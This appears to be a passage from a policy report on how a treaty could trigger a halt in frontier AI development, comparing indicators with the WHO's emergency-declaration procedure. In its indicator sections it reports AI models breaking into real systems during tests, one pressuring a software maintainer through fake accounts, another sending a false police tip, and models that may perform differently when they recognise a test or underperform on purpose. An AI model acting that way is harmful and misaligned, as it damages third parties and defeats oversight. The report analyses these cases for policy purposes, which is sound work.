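Nobody can responsibly run the ideal test, in which novices would try to build the weapon with a model's help and some equipment. Testers can have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so they mostly use quick question sets that are easier than the real task. If a model fails these, the developer can argue that it is far from the tripwire. A pass is less informative, because the model may have seen similar questions in training. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

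By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind, each allowing for a pause in development. Developers still use these tripwires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's first weapons threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons.

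The promise to stop has not lasted as well. OpenAI's policy, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. The obvious reason is competition, since a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. A treaty that bound every leading developer would remove much of that problem, so the companies' retreat is stronger evidence against voluntary tripwires than against tripwires in general.

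Test scores also move quickly. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That is an average rise of more than 6 points a month. If drafters had set a trigger at 50 per cent in July 2025 because it seemed safely distant, models might have passed it before negotiations ended.

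A test is no longer useful to drafters once the best models score near its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 in 2023 and 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93, and companies have stopped reporting their results.

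Epoch avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, which can keep rising after individual tests stop being useful. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years studied as in the two years before. But the index is imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty set the trigger at 155, somebody would have to decide whether that model had crossed it, because the range includes scores above and below the trigger.

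Outsiders also tend to test models late. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trigger that relied on released models would not have reflected that difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could shorten the delay.

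A developer that wants a low score can test its model with poor instructions or without useful tools. Even honest testers make such choices. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's on the index, it ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A competitor hoping to set off a halt could look for the configuration that gets the highest score from another developer's model.

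A model can also affect its own test results. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may therefore have attacked less partly because they recognised the test, and the scores alone cannot show how much of the improvement this explains. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately perform below its ability.

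### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed an indicator that doesn't depend on test questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces its loss is

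−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better.

Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. This is close to an automatic trigger with a release condition. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

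Perplexity has advantages over test scores. It is a single number whose limit no model has yet reached, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It might therefore warn of abilities that no test yet covers. On OpenAI's data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Its best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November.

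Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. A halt triggered by log-perplexity below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3.

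Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the end of the training schedule or by training partly for something other than next-word prediction, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing. To make a finished model look weak on capability tests, by contrast, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

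The remaining drawback of a cap on pretraining is that it would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. The misbehaviour score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which weakens the comparison, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. One argument in favour of a cap is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

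Researchers can partly measure how much progress a cap would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At constant perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the leading models of this type. On this evidence, a cap would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the largest companies, and a cap would push developers to put more effort into the later stages.

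Loss figures from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but each company used its own data, so the difference doesn't show which model is better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the figures vary with how a model divides text into pieces. A common dataset held by a third party would solve part of this problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a dataset would be fairly easy to make, but that auditors would also have to read the training code. They give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable the model is, its perplexity is infinite on text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct letter a probability of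 zero.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They expect auditors to notice crude gaming and think developers could amend the standard as they learn. They worry more that, during the limit, researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. If a company then broke the limit, or governments relaxed it, that company could jump most of the way back to the original trend. A halt triggered by any other indicator would have the same problem unless the duties also covered research.

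Kaplan and Pachocki partly agree, since both would use several measurements. Pachocki asked for perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. In a treaty, some of these measures could support a halt while others did not. An automatic trigger would therefore need a rule for combining them, which the drafters would have to choose in advance.

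### AI doing AI research

Many people who want a halt fear a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors faster than humans can supervise. An indicator that tracked this loop would measure the danger they fear more directly than compute or general test scores do. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

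*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents the most developed measurement, a set of eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model under test designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries the experiments out so that programming skill doesn't affect the result. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The human baseline is the best attempt at each problem among 24 experts recruited for the study.

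The score is the experimental compute the expert used divided by the compute a model needs to match the expert's result, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it needed about 17 chip-hours to match what the best expert achieved with 40, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The leading score doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. At that pace, a score reported three months late is about half the current one.

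A treaty rule such as "halt when the ratio passes 2" would be hard to apply, because the 95 per cent range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15, barely ahead of the experts, to 4.37, far ahead of them. Whether there was a sudden speed-up also depends on what is measured. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead of the compute they took, they found no break in the trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Two honest officials could therefore look at the same experiment and disagree about whether anything unusual had happened in 2026.

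Measurements of other parts of research give different results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models judge which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political science the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A feedback loop might not need models that choose good questions, if people supply the questions and models do the rest.

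TasteVal's eight problems are kept secret so that they don't leak into training data, but this means a government facing a halt would have to trust the testers. Companies' own records offer a more direct measure, such as how much of their research AI carries out and how often a human checks it. A company could easily distort these figures by keeping a person nominally in charge of every experiment or by classifying the model's work as engineering. A state running a secret project would report nothing.

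### Serious incidents

Counting incidents avoids the question of what a test score means, because something has already gone wrong outside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

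The reports often came long after the events. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October. Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic reported this on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune, the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

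Suppose a treaty had set the trigger at three serious incidents in a month. The attack on Hugging Face, the institute's test and the false tip would have met it in July, but anyone relying on those cases could not have counted all three before October. The false tip might not count as serious, since it went to a spam folder and did little harm. Somebody would have to settle the dispute over severity, and their grade would decide whether the halt started.

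The number of incidents counted also depends on how many models are running and how hard people look for incidents. After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a sensible precaution that should reduce the number of incidents even if the models behave no better. Dividing incidents by hours of use would help, but only the developers know how many hours their models are used.

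Of the five indicators, this one gives developers the strongest reason not to look for incidents. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than a careless competitor, and under an automatic trigger those reports could stop its own training. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, but that protection is hard to offer when the report itself triggers the halt. A state that wanted a halt could also provoke an incident with a rival's model. A model might also hide what it had done, although Anthropic found no sign that its models tried to do so in its four cases.

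Incidents are still worth counting because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on a test designer's guess about what danger looks like. The victim may also notice an incident, as Hugging Face did, even when the developer stays silent. But if incidents were the only trigger, the halt could begin only after damage had been done, and an early loss of control might be too large to serve as a warning.

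### Acting before the line is reached

A visible threshold changes behaviour before anyone reaches it. China's stock exchanges saw this in January 2016, when they introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading in a falling market. A 5 per cent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in a couple of minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

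Economists call this the magnet effect. An investor who might have waited sells at once for fear of being locked in, and the selling pushes the index towards the level that triggers the circuit breaker. China's falling currency and investors' existing nervousness also contributed, but the speed of the last two points of the fall suggests that people were rushing to sell before trading halted.

AI developers who saw an indicator approaching its threshold would have a similar reason to hurry. They could start their largest run early, or move more chips onto a run already under way to finish it before the halt. If the indicator were compute or test scores, this rush would push the reading past the threshold. Publishing the readings would warn every developer at the same time, while keeping them secret would warn only those who had the figures, which for perplexity usually means the leading developer.

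The delay between the finding and the start of duties matters for the same reason. Under the oil agency's timetable it can last up to 23 days, in which a developer with a nearly finished model could do a great deal of training. Drafters could remove much of the benefit of rushing by requiring developers to discard whatever they had trained after the date of the finding.

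## Activation by an official advised by experts: the WHO's emergency declaration

Governments can write a threshold only for a danger they can describe beforehand. In public health, they tried for half a century to list the dangers in advance. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted its first rules on epidemics in 1951. They covered a short list of diseases, which eventually shrank to cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease new to science, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, those rules did not require any of them to report it.

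Two years later the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, replaced the list with a procedure. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the Director-General takes expert advice and decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. The event can involve any disease, known or unknown, or a chemical or radioactive release.

### From a report to a declaration

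The procedure begins in the country where the outbreak occurs. Officials there ask four questions about it:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. Whatever the answers, states must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. This step is close to an automatic trigger, but it activates only a report.

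The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when officials assess the event, so a state that has few laboratories or avoids investigating can miss an outbreak for weeks without breaching it. The Regulations partly address this by letting WHO use reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. WHO must then ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply. If the state turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

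The Director-General then decides. Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers public health in other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition contains no numbers. Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected states
- the four questions
- the advice of an Emergency Committee
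- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

Article 12 doesn't rank these factors. The Director-General has to consider the committee's advice but can reject it.

The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee for each event from a roster of experts, choosing people who know the disease and come from different regions. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state, and affected states may also present their views to the committee. So the official who receives the advice picks the advisers, and a government that may lose trade and tourism can try to influence them.

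That government has no veto. If it agrees with the Director-General that there is an emergency, the Director-General has to consult the committee only on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee advises on the declaration itself and the Director-General makes the final decision. In practice, Directors-General consulted a committee before every declaration until May 2026.

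### What a declaration does

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. They may include screening travellers, isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". Under Article 43, states may adopt stricter measures if they have scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. WHO can ask a government to reconsider, but cannot penalise it.

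The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026 shows how little the WHO's advice can restrain governments. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, on the grounds that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Within days the United States banned entry to travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days, citing the football World Cup. The legal researcher Reza Khabook argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that such blanket bans are hard to reconcile with Article 43.

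Declarations still matter because governments, courts and other organizations attach consequences to them. According to Khabook, governments cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees during COVID-19, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. In 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat treated the Ebola declaration as the start of its 100 Days Mission, an effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days (*Day Zero*, 2026). A declaration also allows WHO to share with all states information that it would usually have to withhold.

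The declaration's weak legal effect helps explain why states give one official such broad discretion. A government that thinks the Director-General is wrong can ignore the advice. If a declaration obliged states to stop training AI models, they would probably want narrower criteria, or a way to overrule the official, before agreeing to it.

### The 2024 amendments

The Assembly amended the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

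- it has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving all of government and society.

The Director-General decides whether to declare the higher level by the same procedure, after finding that a PHEIC exists. The words "high risk" allow a declaration before hospitals are full, much as the oil treaty allows a finding based on an expected loss.

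The new level changes little within the Regulations, because the articles on response and recommendations apply to any PHEIC. It would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025. The treaty has no emergency procedure of its own, so it relies on the Director-General's determinations. Under its planned system for sharing viruses and vaccines, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic emergency.

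Other amendments require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. A new committee of states will help implement the Regulations but cannot enforce them. The World Health Assembly adopted the package in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), a resolution that also requires the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for deciding on emergencies. At its eightieth session, in 2027, the Assembly plans to review how the amended Regulations are working.

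Amendments bind every state that doesn't reject them within ten months. Eleven states rejected the amendments that added the pandemic emergency: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds, mainly sovereignty. While a rejection stands, the older text applies to that state. If the WHO declared a pandemic emergency, the state would have accepted the underlying PHEIC but not the higher level, and lawyers could dispute the legal consequences.

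The United States has also left WHO. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The Regulations apply to WHO's members and have a separate procedure for non-members to join them, so it's unclear how far they still bind the United States.

WHO has cut programmes, including some in the Congo and Uganda, since losing the United States, its largest contributor. Washington also cancelled about 80 per cent of the global health awards made by its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for thousands of community health workers who noticed outbreaks early. Völkerrechtsblog links the loss of those networks to American officials learning of the 2026 Ebola outbreak only after it had crossed borders. The Director-General can still declare emergencies without the United States, but has less money and poorer information. The problem would be worse for an AI agreement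 that lost a country with leading developers, because much of the training it was meant to monitor would happen there.

### Nine declarations

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs, none of them in 2025.

| Event | First report | Declared | Days | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | August 2010 |
| Polio | No single first report | 5 May 2014 | – | Still in force |
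| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | March 2016 |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | No single first report | 14 August 2024 | – | September 2025 |
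| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | Still in force |

The starting dates in the table are not strictly comparable. The COVID-19 count starts on the day WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities. The Zika count starts with Brazil's report of a rise in babies born with small heads, which was the main reason for the Zika declaration. The 2026 count starts on the day the Congo officially declared the outbreak after laboratory confirmation, but WHO may have heard of suspicious deaths earlier.

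The median time to declaration was 77 days for the seven declarations with a starting date. The oil agency's treaty allows at most 8 days from a finding to confirmed activation, although that count starts later, once the Secretariat has assessed the loss. The fastest and slowest declarations both concerned Ebola in the same part of the eastern Congo, so the type of disease cannot explain the difference between them.

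### Influenza in 2009 and the advisers' interests

Mexico reported an unusual outbreak of respiratory illness in mid-April 2009, and on 18 April the United States reported infections with a new influenza virus. A week later, on the committee's advice, Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first PHEIC. On 11 June, after consulting the committee again, she declared the outbreak a pandemic, the top phase of a separate WHO scale for influenza.

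The second announcement had large financial consequences because several European governments had signed "sleeping" contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The disease then proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with unused vaccine. A later WHO-sponsored study estimated that the pandemic killed about as many people as seasonal influenza does, but that the victims were younger and so lost more years of life.

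Critics asked who had advised Chan. WHO had kept secret the names of all committee members except the chair, saying this protected them from lobbying. In June 2010, in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, the journalists Cohen and Carter reported that experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from that guidance. A report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of lacking transparency. Others pointed out that WHO had removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from its online description of a pandemic shortly before announcing one.

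An outside review under Harvey Fineberg, then head of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the members' names secret and for handling conflicts of interest poorly. The Director-General had appointed the reviewers, as the Regulations provide, which somewhat weakens the finding of no commercial influence. But the virus was new and spreading between continents, which is what both the PHEIC definition and the influenza scale covered, and the scale's formal phases did not require the disease to be severe.

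The WHO now publishes the names of committee members, which makes conflicts of interest easier to spot, but outsiders can still tie contracts to a declaration. An AI trigger could likewise lead to insurance policies or supply contracts that pay out on activation. The official and advisers would then face pressure from people with no role in the treaty.

### Ebola in the Congo, 2018–19

On 1 August 2018 the Congo reported an outbreak in a conflict zone near its borders with Uganda and Rwanda. The Emergency Committee met in October and advised against declaring a PHEIC "at this time". In April 2019 it again advised against a declaration, seeing "no added benefit" in one.

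The disease reached Uganda in June, by which time more than 1,400 people had died. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for the Congo and the region but advised that it did not meet all three parts of the definition. It saw a low risk of wider spread and a high risk that a declaration would damage the Congo's economy. On 14 July doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of a million people with an international airport. Three days later the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared a PHEIC.

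Michael Osterholm, a prominent American epidemiologist, had called the outbreak a petrol can waiting for a match, and many public health lawyers thought it met the definition long before July. But the committee's worry about side effects was reasonable. A declaration could have led neighbours to close their borders, which would have hurt the economy and driven travellers to unmonitored crossings. The American and Canadian restrictions of 2026 suggest the danger was real. WHO and the Congolese government were already fighting the outbreak with an experimental vaccine, and did not need a declaration to continue.

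The committee's approach raises a legal difficulty because the definition concerns the event, but the committee also judged the effects of declaring an emergency. Experts advising on an AI halt would face the same temptation. They might agree that the criteria were met and still advise against activation because of the harm it would do.

### COVID-19

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Tedros asked it to continue the next day. It was still divided, and he did not declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration because a PHEIC was "restrictive and binary", with no intermediate option.

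WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January. By then, 18 countries outside China had cases. The committee met again that day and almost all members supported a declaration, which Tedros made that evening.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020. If so, the committee's division delayed the declaration by eight days.

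Governments lost more time than that. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, 41 days after the PHEIC, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. An earlier declaration might therefore have gained little unless governments had responded differently. The word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time, and the pandemic emergency level is partly an attempt to give this stronger word a legal basis.

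### Mpox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026

In May 2022, mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and painful sores, began spreading in countries where it had been rare. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, with five deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Opponents cited the low number of deaths, the concentration of cases among men who have sex with men, and the risk of stigmatising them. Supporters argued that the event met the definition and that WHO had a moral duty to use every available tool.

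Tedros declared a PHEIC on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. He explained that the disease had spread quickly through new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well enough. WHO published the arguments of both groups, so outsiders could see what he had weighed. When a new variant spread in Africa two years later, Tedros agreed with the committee and told reporters that he had accepted its advice, according to The Express Tribune's *WHO declares mpox a global emergency* (2024).

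In May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC before an Emergency Committee existed, which WHO (2026) confirmed at a briefing had never happened before. By 16 May laboratories had confirmed eight Ebola cases in the Congo and two in Uganda, and officials suspected 246 cases and 80 deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, an Ebola species with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared the emergency on 17 May, saying that urgent action was needed. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and three days later he issued the formal recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

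The Director-General came to rely less on the committee's prior approval. In 2019 and January 2020 Tedros waited for its support, in 2022 he overruled it, and in 2026 he acted first. The Regulations allowed all of this from the start, so the speed of a delegated trigger can depend heavily on the habits of the person who holds the power. A more cautious successor could go back to waiting for the committee.

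The early declaration did not contain the outbreak. The disease also reached Kenya and Nigeria. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres. By 24 November the Congo had more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), and the PHEIC remained in force. Nobody knows how many people would have died if Tedros had waited. Responders had no approved vaccine, worked amid heavy fighting and started late because the virus had circulated undetected for some time.

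### How consistently committees have applied the criteria

In *An Analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined the 66 statements that committees had issued on nine outbreaks, noting which parts of the PHEIC definition each committee cited and how it explained its advice. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and in many cases did not explain which ones the event had met. The study covers only published statements, so some of the inconsistency may come from how they were drafted. But affected governments and the public have little else to judge the advice by.

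Before October 2018, committees had advised against a declaration 13 times, ten of them over MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East. Each time they wrote that the event did not meet the conditions or did not constitute a PHEIC. In the Congo statements, the committee gave a new kind of reason, "no added benefit", which had no basis in the definition. *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making* (Eccleston-Turner and Kamradt-Scott, 2019) used the case to argue for more open proceedings.

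*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compared the 2009 influenza, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies. Slow international mobilisation caused more delay than poor surveillance did. The response was quicker when the disease was new and when American citizens caught it, but not when the outbreak was more severe or threatened more people. Three outbreaks are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper presents these as hypotheses. The West African case fits them. The declaration came in August 2014, after months of intense transmission in three countries and shortly after infected Americans had been flown home.

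Decisions to end an emergency are also inconsistent. The polio declaration has been in force for more than twelve years, a long time for an event classed as "extraordinary". Keeping it in force helps maintain pressure on governments to finish eradicating the disease, but this reason, too, is based on the effects of a declaration.

### Is the decision political?

One reason critics call the decision political is that the Director-General depends on governments, which elect him, fund WHO and control access to outbreaks. WHO could lose that access if it declared an emergency over a government's objections. In January 2020 Tedros needed China's cooperation to learn about the virus, and he praised China's response in terms that many found excessive. But these pressures are easier to document than their effect on the decision. The committee was also divided that month, and its uncertainty is enough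 to explain the delay.

Another complaint is that committees and Directors-General consider trade, stigma and the reaction of other states instead of disease alone. Defenders of the procedure reply that states wanted judgement in 2005. They had just seen a fixed list of diseases fail, and they chose words such as "extraordinary" so that the rules would cover events nobody had foreseen. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider interference with international traffic. If the decision needed no judgement, WHO could replace the official with a formula, but the pandemic bonds showed that a formula can fail in an outbreak its drafters had not foreseen.

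That is a good answer to the demand for a mechanical test, but a weaker one to the charge of inconsistency, because an official can exercise judgement and still explain how an event meets each part of the definition. Committees could first state whether the event met the definition, then advise separately on whether declaring an emergency would do more harm than good. In April 2019 this would have shown the public whether the experts doubted that the event was serious enough or were worried about the effects of a declaration.

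### The argument over an intermediate alert

Several expert reviews have proposed a level of alert below the PHEIC. A panel that assessed WHO's performance in the West African Ebola epidemic suggested one in 2015. In 2016 a review committee proposed an International Public Health Alert for events that were serious but not yet global emergencies, and in 2021 another proposed a World Alert and Response Notice. The United States included an intermediate alert in the amendments it proposed in 2022.

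Supporters of a lower alert level argue that a single yes-or-no decision makes experts wait. If a PHEIC may set off border closures, a committee will want strong evidence before recommending one, and by the time it has that evidence, the best moment to contain the disease has often passed. With a lower level, the January 2020 committee could have issued a warning on the 22nd without deciding whether the outbreak was already a global emergency. The Congo committee could have recognised a regional emergency in June 2019, when it described the outbreak in almost those words.

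Opponents expect a lower alert level to create disputes about which level an event belongs to. Governments might impose travel bans at the first alert, so the affected country would suffer just as much and have a stronger reason to hide outbreaks. They might also treat anything short of a PHEIC as a sign that they could wait. WHO already publishes outbreak notices without declaring an emergency, and many governments give them little attention, so giving them a new name might not change much.

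During the 2024 negotiations, states rejected an "early action alert" for events less serious than a PHEIC and adopted a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The new level may help governments recognise the worst outbreaks, but it doesn't make it easier to issue a first warning. Regional bodies partly fill this gap. Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, has its own emergency declaration and used it for mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO acted.

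The 2026 Ebola declaration may have done more than the amendments to provide an early alert, since Tedros made it when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases. If his successors declare as early, the PHEIC will become the first warning, and the pandemic emergency will become the signal for a worldwide crisis. But his successors would also declare more emergencies that turned out to be small, and governments that already disregard some recommendations might take the next declaration less seriously.

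## Who could be given the power to declare an AI emergency

No one can declare an AI emergency the way the WHO's Director-General can declare one over an epidemic. States that wanted a delegated trigger would have to create an office for it or expand the role of an existing body. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the second approach, relying on AI safety institutes.

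### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The institutes set the compute threshold that brings a model under oversight, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. A developer whose model is above the threshold can continue, but it has to let an institute or another public body test the model during development, at intervals that the institutes approve and with at least partial access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and its handling of risk.

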